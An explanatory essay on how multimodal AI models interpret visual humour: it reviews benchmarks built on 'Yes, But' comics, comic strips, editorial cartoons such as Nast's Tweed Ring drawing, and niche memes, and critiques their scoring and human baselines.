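An artist who draws a car next to a crouching cheetah wants the viewer to find what the two have in common, but the same side-by-side layout can also show a conflict. The illustrator Anton Gudim uses it this way in his two-panel comic series "Yes, But". The "yes" panel shows an ordinary scene, and the "but" panel shows another that undercuts it. Examples in My Modern Met's *Amusing ‘Yes, But’ Comics Depict the Funny Contradictions Found in Everyday Life* include a big bowl of salad greens under a heap of mayonnaise and a beautiful landscape that sets off somebody's allergies.

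The salad comic is mild satire because it makes fun of a habit, while the landscape comic criticises nobody. The sharpest comics in the series expose a double standard by showing somebody follow a rule in one panel and ignore it in the other.

### One comic, step by step

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Juxtaposition*, introduce their dataset with a Gudim comic about ducks. A reader can work through it in four steps:

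1. Describe each panel. In the first, a driver has stopped to let some ducks cross the road. In the second, the driver goes into a restaurant with "Peking Duck" on its sign.
2. Relate the panels. The same person appears in both, and so do ducks, first as animals and then as food.
3. Name the contradiction. The driver takes care not to hurt the ducks on the road and then sets off to eat one.
4. State the moral. In Hu and colleagues' version, the value people place on an animal's life depends on the situation.

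A mistake at any step leads to a misreading. Someone who overlooks the sign sees only a driver going out for dinner. Someone who takes the drivers for two different people sees a difference of opinion instead of a double standard. A reader can also recognise the contradiction but draw the wrong moral. One of the wrong answer choices Hu and colleagues provide is that animals need no empathy because people will eat them anyway, which would justify the driver's behaviour.

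In incongruity-resolution theory, the restaurant scene is the incongruity, and the rule that resolves it is that people are kind to animals selectively. Neither panel shows that rule or the underlying norm that kindness should be consistent. The order of the panels also matters, because if the restaurant came first, the comic might be about a diner who had a change of heart.

### Two datasets with the same name

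Two research groups each released a dataset named YesBut in 2024. Both took comics from Gudim's series, so the datasets probably share many originals, but the tests differ. In *YesBut*, Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) have models detect, explain and complete satirical images. Hu and colleagues have them describe a comic, name its contradiction, and choose its message and title. A larger version of Hu and colleagues' dataset, YesBut-v2, followed in 2025.

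| | Images | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| YesBut, Nandy and colleagues | 1,084 satirical and 1,463 non-satirical | Detection, explanation, completion |
| YesBut, Hu and colleagues | 348 comics | Description, contradiction, message, title |
| YesBut-v2 | 1,262 comics | The same four |

Vural and colleagues tried their cartoon-trained model on a YesBut test with questions about messages and titles, so the test belongs to the second family.

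### Detecting satire in redrawn comics

Nandy and colleagues used 283 of Gudim's comics. Five annotators described both panels of each comic and wrote out its punchline. To add other drawing styles, the researchers gave the panel descriptions to DALL-E 3, an image generator, which redrew every panel as black stick figures and again as 3D silhouettes. Combining original and redrawn panels gave eight new versions of each comic. A graduate student judged that 801 of the 2,264 new images still worked as satire and 1,463 did not.

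All the "non-satirical" images are therefore redrawings in which the joke no longer works. The detection task tests whether a model agrees with one student about which redrawings still make sense, not whether it can tell satire from ordinary pictures. The prompt accordingly told the models that the two halves might make no sense together or be extremely funny.

Nandy and colleagues tested early versions of GPT-4 and Gemini with image input, along with three open models, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Kosmos-2. None was more accurate than always answering "not satirical", which would be right 57.4% of the time. The highest accuracy was 57.0%, from Kosmos-2 with an instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, Kosmos-2 had the highest F1, 59.7%, and an accuracy of 42.6%. Calling every image satirical would give exactly those two figures, since precision would be 1,084 ÷ 2,547, or 0.426,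 and recall would be 1, for an F1 of 0.597. The model therefore almost certainly answered "yes" every time, although Nandy and colleagues credit the result to its skill at linking words to parts of a picture.

In the completion task, the model sees one panel and chooses the other from two options. Gemini did best with 61.8%, and the other models scored between 40% and 61%. With only 150 questions, guessing would often score anywhere from 42% to 58%, so Gemini did better than guessing, but only slightly.

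In the explanation task, the models had to say why an image was funny or satirical. Three students who had not seen the comics during annotation judged the answers for 30 images. The best model scored 40 points below human-written explanations on correctness and 37 points below them on faithfulness to the picture.

In a separate set of 119 real photographs in the "yes, but" style, collected from Instagram, GPT-4 called 93% satirical but explained only 46% correctly. Gemini called 81% satirical and explained 19% correctly. Every photograph was satirical, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would do well at detection. The explanation scores are the better measure of what these models understood in 2024. OpenAI and Google have released far stronger models since.

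### Choosing the message and the title

Hu and colleagues collected captionless comics, mostly by Gudim, from X and Pinterest. GPT-4 drafted a description, a contradiction, a message and a title for each comic, and eight human judges corrected the drafts. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong options for the message and title questions. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

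Claude 3 Opus chose the right message for 84.1% of the comics and GPT-4 for 82.8%. Titles were harder, with the open model LLaVA-1.6-34B doing best at 63.3%, followed by GPT-4 at 60.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to titles being shorter and more abstract than messages and not spelling out the idea.

Three judges rated the answers to the two writing tasks for 30 comics on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's descriptions averaged 3.75 for correctness, but its accounts of the contradictions averaged 3.10. The other four models also scored lower on contradictions than on descriptions. The models misread the comics in several ways.

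In one comic, a disposable razor lasts its owner a lifetime. GPT-4 wrote that the razor wears out disappointingly soon, which reverses the joke. In another, the owner of an enormous bed sleeps on a small part of it while belongings cover the rest. One model interpreted this as two beds of different sizes, and another as two different people. A third comic shows a barista's careful latte art and then the lid that hides it. Claude 3 Opus identified the lid but interpreted the comic as being about plastic waste, a common complaint about disposable cups that has nothing to do with the latte art.

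### How much of the problem is seeing?

To measure the effect of better descriptions, Hu and colleagues gave human-written descriptions of the comics to Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images. It chose the right message 89.3% of the time and the right title 73.5% of the time, outperforming all the models that were given the comics as images. With descriptions generated by LLaVA-1.6-13B instead, it scored 72.1% and 49.7%.

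This suggests that models fail mostly at seeing and that inference is easier for them. However, the human descriptions give away part of the answer, as Hessel and colleagues' notes on the New Yorker cartoons did. One description, of a comic about a cute fox-shaped mug, begins by stating that the panels give contradictory views of the mug, then explains that the ears get in the way of drinking. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much a model would gain from better vision alone.

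Models' own descriptions of the comics helped them little. Hu and colleagues had four multimodal models describe each comic, then answer with the description included in the prompt. All four did worse on the title task, with LLaVA-1.6-13B falling from 55.1% to 48.8%. Mistakes in a description can mislead the model that wrote it, and the description also lengthens the prompt.

### YesBut-v2

Tuo Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When ‘Yes’ Meets ‘But’*, enlarged the dataset to 1,262 comics, some with Chinese or Russian text. By their count, 58% of the comics contain text, and 86% require the reader to have social knowledge of things such as norms, customs or current references.

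| Model | Message, 2024 set | Title, 2024 set | Message, v2 | Title, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 69.2% | 55.1% | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 82.8% | 60.3% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.1% | 56.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | – | – | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Three people, 50 comics | – | – | 91.3% | 97.5% |

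The best title score rose from 63.3% to 81.3% between the two versions, but only part of this gain reflects better models. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which both studies tested, gained almost 20 points on titles and only two on messages, so the title questions in the new version are evidently easier.

In Liang and colleagues' results, seven of the 13 multimodal models did better on titles than on messages, although the paper describes titles as the harder task for almost every model. People also found the titles easier. The gaps of 11 and 17 points between people and GPT-4o are approximate, because the human figures come from three participants who answered questions on 50 random comics, while GPT-4o's scores cover the whole dataset. OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

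GPT-4o still made basic mistakes in describing the comics. It mistook flower petals for slices of ham, and a smaller model mistook them for pink beans. Another comic shows a "50% off" sale where every garment has been cut in half, but GPT-4o's description left out the cut. A model that misses this detail can't explain the joke, even if it reads the sign, recognises the shop and knows what a discount is.

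Liang and colleagues also tested whether the models were mixing up the two panels by giving five models the panels as separate images. Their paper says this consistently hurt performance, but when the models answered directly, three of the ten scores rose and none changed by more than about two points. Telling the panels apart was therefore not the main difficulty.

Two other experiments suggest that models have difficulties after perceiving the image. When the prompt included notes on the social knowledge behind a comic, every model did at least as well as it had without them. And when Liang and colleagues trained only the language part of the models, on 20,000 comic descriptions invented by GPT-4o, scores for choosing the comic's message rose by 8.6 points for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 4.9 for the 13B version. The part that processes images did not change, so the models must have improved at drawing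 inferences or at answering this kind of question.

### SatireDecoder: local and global readings

Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SatireDecoder*, tried to improve both seeing and inference without any training. They surround a multimodal model with smaller programs and test the combination on Nandy and colleagues' satirical images. In one comic, a woman exercises on a running machine, but to get to the gym she takes the elevator instead of the stairs. The method handles it as follows:

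1. RAM, a program that tags images, lists the objects in each panel. For the second panel, it lists a woman, a gym, an elevator, stairs and gym clothes. This is the local reading.
2. BLIP, a captioning program, writes a sentence about each panel as a whole. This is the global reading.
3. Qwen2, a language model, compares the two panels' lists and sentences and notes the differences.
4. The multimodal model receives the picture and all of these notes. It lists the objects, describes the scenes and then explains the satire.

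The model repeats the first two parts of step 4 at different temperatures, a setting that controls how varied its output is. For the objects, the method keeps the list that agrees best with RAM's:

agreement = objects in both lists ÷ objects in either list

If the model lists a woman, a gym, an elevator and a mirror, three objects are in both lists and six are in at least one, so the agreement is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. If it lists the stairs instead of the mirror, the agreement is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and the list includes all the objects the joke depends on. The method keeps the scene description closest in meaning to BLIP's sentence.

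Jiang and colleagues call this step "uncertainty analysis", but it measures how closely the model agrees with RAM and BLIP, not the model's uncertainty. It works when RAM and BLIP are right, but a model that spotted a detail RAM had missed would score lower.

Three people judged whether the explanations of 100 images were correct. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers and includes a version of the method without the selection step.

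| Model | Alone | Without selection | Full SatireDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 25.7% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 27.3% | 47.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.0% | 34.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.3% | 65.7% | 71.3% |

To find out which parts mattered, Jiang and colleagues removed them from the LLaVA version one at a time. The score fell by 8 points without Qwen2's comparison of the panels, 12 without RAM's object lists, 15 without BLIP's sentences and 19 without the selection step. The comparison is the only one of these parts that deals purely with inference, and removing it lowered the score least. On these figures, SatireDecoder helps mainly by improving what the model sees.

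In one of their examples, a comic shows a pair of expensive limited-edition football boots and then a player shooting wide of the goal. Without the selection step, LLaVA described a luxury item in a casual game. With it, LLaVA identified the missed shot and explained that expensive boots don't make anyone a better player.

However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the parts. Qwen2 works from RAM's lists and BLIP's sentences, so removing either one also damages the inference step. The prompt adds a second complication by telling the model that the image is satirical, that it has a "yes" half and a "but" half, and that it should reason in three steps. All the reduced versions kept this prompt, and none fell below 43.3%, 18 points above LLaVA alone. Some of that remaining gain may come from telling the model how such comics work, but Jiang and colleagues' comparisons don't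 include the prompt by itself.

Better perception also helps less when a model already recognises what is in a picture fairly well. Qwen2.5-VL gained only 10 points in correctness, compared with 37 for LLaVA. Its score for faithfulness to the picture rose by 18 points, so it invented fewer objects but still did not always interpret the satire correctly. The remaining mistakes depend more on inference and social knowledge.

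### What longer strips add

A "yes, but" comic has two panels with fixed roles, but in a longer strip the reader has to work out the role of each panel. Suppose that a man waters a plant in the first panel, repots it in the second and moves it into the sun in the third. In the fourth, a visitor turns the pot round to reveal a label, "100% plastic". The reader has to recognise the man and the plant in each panel, although their size and the angle may change. They also have to infer that days or weeks pass between panels, since otherwise there is no wasted effort to laugh at. The punchline works only because of the first three panels. If the label came first, the joke would be different, because the reader would know from the start that the man was wasting his effort.

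*Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PixelHumor, a dataset of 2,800 multi-panel online comics by seven creators. The sources include *Peanuts*, *Garfield*, *XKCD* and *Cyanide and Happiness*. Eight undergraduates annotated the comics in pairs, and a third person settled disagreements. Models have to identify whether a comic is funny, which panel matters most for the joke, and whether the humour comes mainly from words or pictures. They also have to classify the style of humour, explain the joke and put panels in the right order.

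The first of these questions is useless for comparing models, because nearly all of the comics are funny and "yes" is almost always right. All six models scored an F1 of about 0.98. Their scores differed much more when they had to find the panel that carries the joke. GPT-4o scored 0.77 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.72, while the four open models scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Even the higher scores call for some caution, because strips usually end with the punchline and a model that always chose the last panel would often be right.

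In the ordering task, the best models reached only 61%, which Ryan and colleagues describe as far below human performance. That is still well above chance, because a three-panel strip has six possible orders and a four-panel strip has 24.

Ordering is also a different skill from getting the joke. A model can place a reply after its question without understanding the humour, or understand the humour but get the order wrong. In one *XKCD* comic, a rocket is about to hit Santa Claus as it takes off. GPT-4o identified both but misinterpreted the event, much like the models that misread the bed and the razor. It thought Santa was hijacking the rocket.

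Ryan and colleagues report that text is the main source of humour in 52% of these comics and works together with the picture in another 32%. These shares are approximate at best, because the published paper still has a drafting note, "assumed; adjust with data", next to the remaining 16%.

*Beyond Single Frames* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) removes this help with StripCipher, a benchmark of strips without words. A model has to explain the story, predict a missing frame and put shuffled frames in order. GPT-4o ordered only 23.9% of the strips correctly, about 56 percentage points below people. The gap between this and the 61% on PixelHumor may partly reflect different strips and scoring, but dialogue also gives clues to order that silent strips lack. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

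## Editorial cartoons: symbols, events and the cartoonist's judgement

Unlike a comic strip, which usually contains its own set-up, an editorial cartoon relies on readers knowing the week's news. The cartoonist also passes judgement on somebody, so even readers who have followed the news have to work out whom the cartoonist blames.

### A circle of men pointing at each other

In August 1871 *Harper's Weekly* printed a cartoon by Thomas Nast in which men stand in a circle, each pointing at the man beside him. The caption reads "Who stole the people's money?" and, below it, "'Twas him." To understand the cartoon, a reader has to recognise the men, decode the symbols, know the event and work out Nast's judgement of the people he drew.

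The fat, bearded man at the front is William Tweed, the "Boss" of Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party organisation that ran New York City. Nast had caricatured him so often that regular readers needed no label. Few would have recognised the city's contractors, so Nast wrote names or trades on some of the lesser figures.

The main symbol is the circle in which the men stand. New Yorkers called Tweed and his associates "the Ring", so the circle identifies the men as a gang. It also lets the accusation pass from one man to the next without ending with any of them.

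The event was an exposé in *The New York Times*, which in July had begun printing figures from the city's secret accounts. The figures showed that contractors had charged enormous sums for work on a new courthouse. Much of the money went back to the Ring. Someone who has never heard of this can see that money is missing, but not what the men have to do with it.

Taken literally, the drawing shows men accusing one another, none of them confesses, and "him" could be any of them. Nast's judgement is that all of them did it, which the caption doesn't state. A reader who believed any one of the pointing men would blame only the man he points at.

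Someone can manage one of these steps and fail the others. Tweed later escaped from custody and fled to Spain. According to a popular account, police there recognised him in 1876 from another Nast cartoon, which showed him gripping two boys who stood for petty thieves. They identified him correctly but took him for a kidnapper.

Tweed thought the drawings did him more harm than the articles. *Look Who's Laughing* (Halldorson, 1995), a master's thesis on the impact of editorial cartoons, reports that Tweed offered Nast $500,000 to stop, and quotes Tweed's complaint: "My constituents can't read; but damn it, they can see pictures!" He assumed that seeing the picture was enough to understand it.

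### Symbols, labels and what lies outside the frame

Many symbols in editorial cartoons are stock figures. Time's article *Hit It If It's Big* complains that American cartoonists bore their readers with Uncle Sam, Justice and Lady Luck. These figures should be the easiest part of a cartoon for a model to interpret, because each has appeared in many drawings with much the same meaning.

Other symbols refer to one person or one scandal. When Senator Edward Kennedy ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1980, the cartoonist Pat Oliphant often drew him with a fish in his pocket. The fish referred to Chappaquiddick, the island where Kennedy drove off a bridge in 1969 and his passenger, Mary Jo Kopechne, died. Halldorson suspects that many readers didn't understand it. General knowledge about fish would not have helped them, and a reader who knew the fish as a Christian symbol might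 have thought it was a comment on Kennedy's religion.

Cartoonists can help readers by labelling what they draw, but labels have become less fashionable. In Time's *Editorial Cartoons*, an essay from the mid-1970s, the cartoonist Bill Mauldin welcomed a trend "more and more away from labels", which he attributed to readers becoming savvier. Drawings without labels are a harder test for a model because it can't simply read who or what a figure represents.

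The linguist Elisabeth El Refaie argued in 2003, using newspaper cartoons, that nobody can identify a visual metaphor by its form alone, and that the line between literal and metaphorical is fuzzy and shifts with the context. Nast's circle fits her argument, because only a reader who knows about the Ring would see it as a metaphor rather than just the way the men are standing.

In a 2009 chapter on editorial cartoons, Joost Schilperoord and Alfons Maes treat the critical stance of a cartoon's metaphor as part of its meaning. A cartoonist who gives a minister a vulture's head is attacking him, whereas an advertiser who gives a car a cheetah's legs is praising the car. A reader who thinks the vulture's head means the minister has good eyesight has identified the metaphor's source and target but missed the criticism.

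Charles Forceville and Liliana Bounegru (2011) distinguish three kinds of context that a reader needs: the cartoon's physical surroundings, knowledge of the world, and knowledge of the medium. Genova (2018), in *Complementarity of Image and Text in Political Cartoons*, counts earlier texts and the cartoon's producer, as well as the drawing and the reader, among the things that shape its meaning. The National Archives' *working with cartoons*, a British guide to using cartoons as historical evidence, tells readers to find out what situation a cartoon comments on before judging its reliability.

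A benchmark that copies a cartoon from a website removes most of this context. The reader in 1871 knew the date and the magazine's politics and had followed several weeks of reporting. A model given only the picture has to reconstruct all of that from its training.

### How often readers miss the point

People often fail to understand editorial cartoons, even those in their own newspapers. In 1968 the journalism researcher LeRoy Carl showed cartoons to people in two small towns and in Ithaca, New York, the home of Cornell University, and compared their interpretations with what the cartoonists said they had meant. Halldorson reports that in the small towns, where the sample was 18 randomly chosen cartoons, 70% completely missed the cartoonists' meaning and 30% understood it fully or partly. In Ithaca, where the sample was partly different, 63% missed it, 15% understood it partly and 22% understood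 it fully.

Halldorson describes these figures as shares of the people polled, but each person presumably interpreted several cartoons, so they are probably averages over interpretations. The figures are also old and come from three American towns. But the rate of complete misses was only seven points lower in a university town, which suggests that education alone doesn't give readers what they need to understand the cartoons.

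Carl's method makes the cartoonist the authority on what a cartoon means. This fits the usual idea of intended meaning, but Halldorson asks whether some cartoons have more than one valid meaning, and whether a cartoon has failed to influence a reader who missed the meaning the artist intended. A reader who thought Nast was mocking New York's voters for trusting these men would have missed his main point, but the reading would be reasonable.

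Evidence from written satire suggests the same. In the 1960s Charles Gruner found no sign that reading satire changed people's attitudes. He later found that it could, if researchers explained the point of the piece beforehand. This would make sense if many of the earlier readers had missed what the satire was criticising.

Halldorson investigated who belongs to the minority that understands cartoons. In autumn 1994 he mailed a survey to 108 members of the Michigan House of Representatives, of whom 66 replied, and had callers phone subscribers to a local newspaper. Of the subscribers they reached, 140 took part and 210 refused. Politically active and educated people were more likely to say that they understood editorial cartoons. He measured only how well people thought they understood them, and Carl's results are a reason to doubt such self-assessments.

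El Refaie later concluded, in *Multiliteracies* (2009), that interpreting a political cartoon draws on several kinds of literacy, including knowledge of past and current events, familiarity with many cultural symbols and experience of thinking analytically about politics. Her chapter *Metaphor in political cartoons*, published the same year, examined how readers interpret the metaphors in particular. Her findings help to explain Carl's numbers, because a reader who lacks any one of these literacies may misunderstand the whole cartoon.

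### DeepEval and its human baseline

Editorial cartoons have no established benchmark comparable to those based on the New Yorker contest. *One missing piece in Vision and Language* (Vivoli, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on how computers process comics. It lists two dozen datasets, mostly of comic books and manga, and none devoted to editorial cartoons. Many of the labels mark the positions of panels, characters and speech balloons, and the survey notes that satire and irony have been little studied in depth. The humour survey by Liang and colleagues includes editorial cartoons in its field, but as one kind of image among several.

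The closest substitute is DeepEval, whose humorous part Vural and colleagues used to test their cartoon-trained model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Uncover Deep Semantics Behind Images?*, collected its 1,001 cartoons from Pinterest, Google searches and Cartoon Movement, a website for political cartoons from around the world. They sorted the cartoons into six categories, including satirical. Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree wrote a literal description, a title and an account of the deeper meaning for each cartoon. In the test, a model sees a cartoon and chooses its description, title and deeper meaning from four options each.

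| | Description | Title | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78.8% | 47.7% | 28.3% |
| CogVLM | 72.8% | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 96.5% | 55.0% | 63.1% |
| People, 100 questions per task | 100% | 94% | 93% |

GPT-4 recognised nearly everything in the cartoons but chose the wrong meaning more than a third of the time. CogVLM had the best meaning score of the nine open models, only seven points above guessing. All ten systems date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have released far stronger models since.

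Yang and colleagues added the human-written description of each cartoon to the prompt, which raised the nine open models' scores for meaning by an average of only six percentage points. The best model reached 41.2%. Hu and colleagues' descriptions of "yes, but" comics often gave away the contradiction, but DeepEval's are fairly literal, and the weak models of the time gained little from them.

Yang and colleagues identify satire as the hardest category for meaning, with scores below 30%. The open models averaged between 16% and 32% over all the cartoons, so satire is less of a special weakness for them than it seems.

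The human score of 93% is hard to reconcile with Carl's readers, who missed the cartoonist's meaning about two times in three. Part of the difference comes from the format, because someone who has no idea what a cartoon means can still guess among four options. If a reader understands a share *k* of the cartoons and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

If partial understanding counts as understanding, *k* was 0.30 in the small towns Carl studied and 0.37 in Ithaca. His readers would score about 48% and 53%, below GPT-4's 63%. This conversion is rough, because the options can suggest an interpretation and because Carl's cartoons came from American newspapers, while DeepEval's came from across the internet. But guessing alone can't explain the gap between 53% and 93%.

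Much of the rest probably comes from how the dataset was made. Two inspectors checked each annotation. If both rejected it, another annotator tried, and if they rejected that too, Yang and colleagues dropped the cartoon as unclear. They say they also left out cartoons whose meaning was seriously disputed. Test-takers therefore saw only cartoons that a similar group of people had already agreed on. The correct answers were the annotators' interpretations, with no input from the cartoonists.

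Excluding disputed cartoons is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, which needs a single right answer. But it also removes the kind of cartoon on which Carl's readers failed, so 93% doesn't measure how well the public understands editorial cartoons. A more informative baseline would include ordinary newspaper readers and people who follow the politics of the country, and report their results separately. It would take the intended meaning from the cartoonist where possible. It would also give readers and models the same information, such as the date of publication, because otherwise the comparison is partly between people who remember the event and a model that has to guess the year.

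### Person, symbol, event and stance

DeepEval's scores don't show which step a model got wrong, and some of its cartoons don't involve all four steps. One shows an endless queue labelled "Critic", a shorter one labelled "Talker" and an empty one labelled "Doer". A reader needs to interpret the queues and see that the artist is mocking people who would rather criticise than act, but doesn't need to recognise a politician or remember an event.

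The design of the questions also makes it easier to choose the right stance. The wrong options for a cartoon are the meanings of other cartoons in the set. Yang and colleagues used a program to pick ones that seemed to suit the picture, then had ChatGPT remove any that were too close to the right answer. A model can therefore often answer correctly by recognising the subject. For Nast's drawing, an option about corruption would stand out from options about pollution or loneliness. A test of stance would need options about the same subject that differ on who was to blame, for instance that Tweed alone was guilty, that the newspaper had invented the scandal, or that every man in the circle took part.

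Research on small models follows a similar pattern. *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Comics for Small MLLMs* (2026) uses a prompt to guide the model through choosing a cartoon's deep meaning. The model first evaluates answers to a set of smaller questions about the picture. It then describes the image, interprets its symbolism and any criticism of society, and compares the options. The prompt covers symbols and, in a general way, stance, but has no separate step for identifying the people or the event. The cartoon with the queues doesn't need that step, but for Nast's cartoon the model would have to identify them unprompted.

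The nearest evidence on recognising people comes from photographs. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of political communication on Instagram, compared how well GPT-4o and FaceNet512, a face-recognition network, found each party's leading candidate in posts and stories. Both made mistakes when candidates wore masks, stood far from the camera or were moving. GPT-4o also failed on a few clear portraits, usually commenting that it could not identify individuals in images. The study attributes these portrait failures to the model's alignment, the training that teaches it what to refuse.

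A test with caricatures could run into the same problem, and counting refusals as errors would underestimate how well the model recognises faces. A researcher can avoid refusals by naming the person in the prompt, but then the test no longer measures recognition. In Stickerkitty's *Cataloguing George W. Bush stickers with ChatGPT 4o* (2024), a cataloguer preparing 16 political stickers for a digital archive told the model that each one was about Bush and asked for a 150-word account of its contents and meaning. The cataloguer thought the results excellent, but this is one person's impression, without a count of errors, and Bush is among the most heavily documented subjects a model could have. Still, the example suggests that a 2024 model could say something useful about political images once it knew whom they were about.

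Events are harder to test fairly. Books and websites have explained Nast's drawing many times, so a model could repeat an explanation from its training data without interpreting the picture. A cartoon from this week avoids that problem, but it refers to news that the model may never have encountered. A model that places a cartoon in the wrong year may describe every figure correctly and still give a fluent account of the wrong dispute. mebis' *Unterstützung bei der Analyse einer Karikatur*, a lesson plan from Bavaria's online platform for schools, has pupils use AI as a step-by-step guide to analysing a cartoon, and lists faulty contextualisation among the things to watch for.

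Jiang and colleagues hold that understanding satire includes identifying its target, but they evaluated SatireDecoder on "yes, but" comics, which mostly make fun of habits and rarely of a particular person.

The paired images in HumorDB suggest a way to test whether a model understands the cartoonist's stance in an editorial cartoon. If an artist redrew Nast's circle so that every man pointed at Tweed, the people, the Ring and the courthouse money would be the same, but the drawing would be about men who save themselves by blaming their boss. A model that gave the same explanation for both versions would have recognised the scandal without understanding what the cartoonist was accusing the men of.

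## The background knowledge a meme assumes

Editorial cartoons are made for readers who follow the news, and many memes are made for readers who know the same novels, games and series as the person who posted them. One Chinese meme shows a man with a long black beard and the striped black hat of an ancient official, his head pasted onto a body in a modern suit. He smirks as he holds up an Oscar statuette. The caption reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral."

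Zhuge Liang and Zhou Yu are rival strategists in the classic Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhou Yu dies after Zhuge Liang outwits him several times, and Zhuge Liang then weeps at his funeral. Many readers think the tears are fake. The joke is that he faked his grief well enough to deserve the award for best actor.

In *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), one model described the official and the statuette correctly but missed the mourning scene. It took the meme to be about political scheming, a reasonable guess given the official's smirk. A more detailed description would not have corrected the guess, because nothing in the image refers to the weeping. The caption names both men, so the model didn't have to recognise a face.

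### Four checklists and one product

MemeBench has 1,253 memes, of which 768 are in Chinese and come from the video platform Bilibili, and 485 are in English and come from Reddit and the meme site ImgFlip. Half the memes are about anime, comics and games. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Bilibili, chose these communities because their memes depend on obscure characters and in-jokes. The memes refer to 2,072 different characters, works and other entities, and 87% of these appear in only one meme, so a model can't do well by knowing a few famous characters.

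An annotator who knows these communities wrote an explanation of each meme. Gemini 3.1 Pro then converted the explanations into four parts, each with a checklist of yes-or-no items. A meme has about twelve items in all. For the Zhuge Liang meme, the parts look roughly like this:

| Part | What an explanation has to cover | First answer | Answer after a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual clues (V) | The caption, the bearded man in an old hat and a modern suit, the statuette | 1 | 1 |
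| Identity (I) | Zhuge Liang, from the novel, and the Oscar | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge (K) | The funeral, and the view that the weeping was staged | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning (R) | Fake grief so convincing that it earns an acting award | 0 | 1 |

A part scores 1 if the answer covers every item on its checklist and 0 otherwise. The overall score for a meme is the product of the four:

Success = V × I × K × R

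The model's first answer scores 1 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0. Its second answer, written after looking up the names, scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Because the factors are multiplied, an answer that explained the joke perfectly but left out one required detail of the picture would score 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.

### What the 26 models scored

Wang and colleagues gave the memes to 26 models without web access and asked them to describe the image, name the characters and works, give the background an outsider would need, and explain the joke. The table shows some of the results, with two people's scores for comparison.

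| | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 150 memes | 97.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.0% | 68.7% | 65.5% | 70.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 37.9% |
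| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.1% | 34.9% | 31.3% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 33.3% | 30.2% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 53.2% | 30.6% | 26.1% | 27.3% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 18.8% | 9.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

All 26 models covered what is visible in the memes better than the background knowledge, by 14.6 to 29.0 points. The gap was 22.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7 points for people. The two people were bilingual and familiar with online meme culture, and they explained a sample of 150 memes while the models explained all 1,253, so the 23-point difference in success between them and Gemini is approximate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since this test.

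A model that fails one part of a meme tends to fail others. If Gemini's failures on the four parts were unrelated, it would get all four right on 0.923 × 0.746 × 0.697 × 0.767, or about 37%, of the memes, but it did so on 60%. This is what one would expect if a single missing fact usually spoils the rest of the explanation. Gemini supplied both the names and the background for about 64% of the memes. It supplied both but missed the joke on only 2% of all memes. Apparently, Gemini could easily infer the joke in these memes once it knew what the picture referred to.

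The parts overlap, however, so this result is partly automatic. The reasoning part of the Zhuge Liang annotation repeats the background point that people see the weeping as acting, so an answer that covers the background already covers much of the reasoning.

The knowledge checklists also include more than some jokes require. On about one meme in nine, Gemini explained the joke correctly without covering all the background. One English meme contrasts the 4 KB of memory NASA used to reach the Moon in 1969 with a modern computer whose 8 GB can barely cope with a Chrome tab. Its annotation lists four facts, including that 8 GB is a basic amount of memory today. A reader who knows only that Chrome uses a lot of memory will get the joke, because the caption supplies the rest. The annotation even lists "4 KB of RAM in 1969" as an identity, although it is just text in the image. The knowledge score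 therefore measures how complete an explanation is as well as whether the model understood the meme.

The four scores can reveal differences between models with similar overall results. Claude Opus 5 and the open model Kimi K2.5 are 0.4 points apart in success, but Opus described the images slightly better and Kimi was almost nine points better at naming characters and works.

The choice of subjects also affects the ranking. On anime, comics and games, Opus succeeded on 23.4% of the memes and GPT-5.6 Sol on 32.2%. Opus was ahead of Sol in each of the other four categories, including films and television (59.2% to 54.4%) and public life (70.6% to 64.7%). A benchmark with fewer anime memes would probably have ranked Opus above Sol.

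### English and Chinese memes

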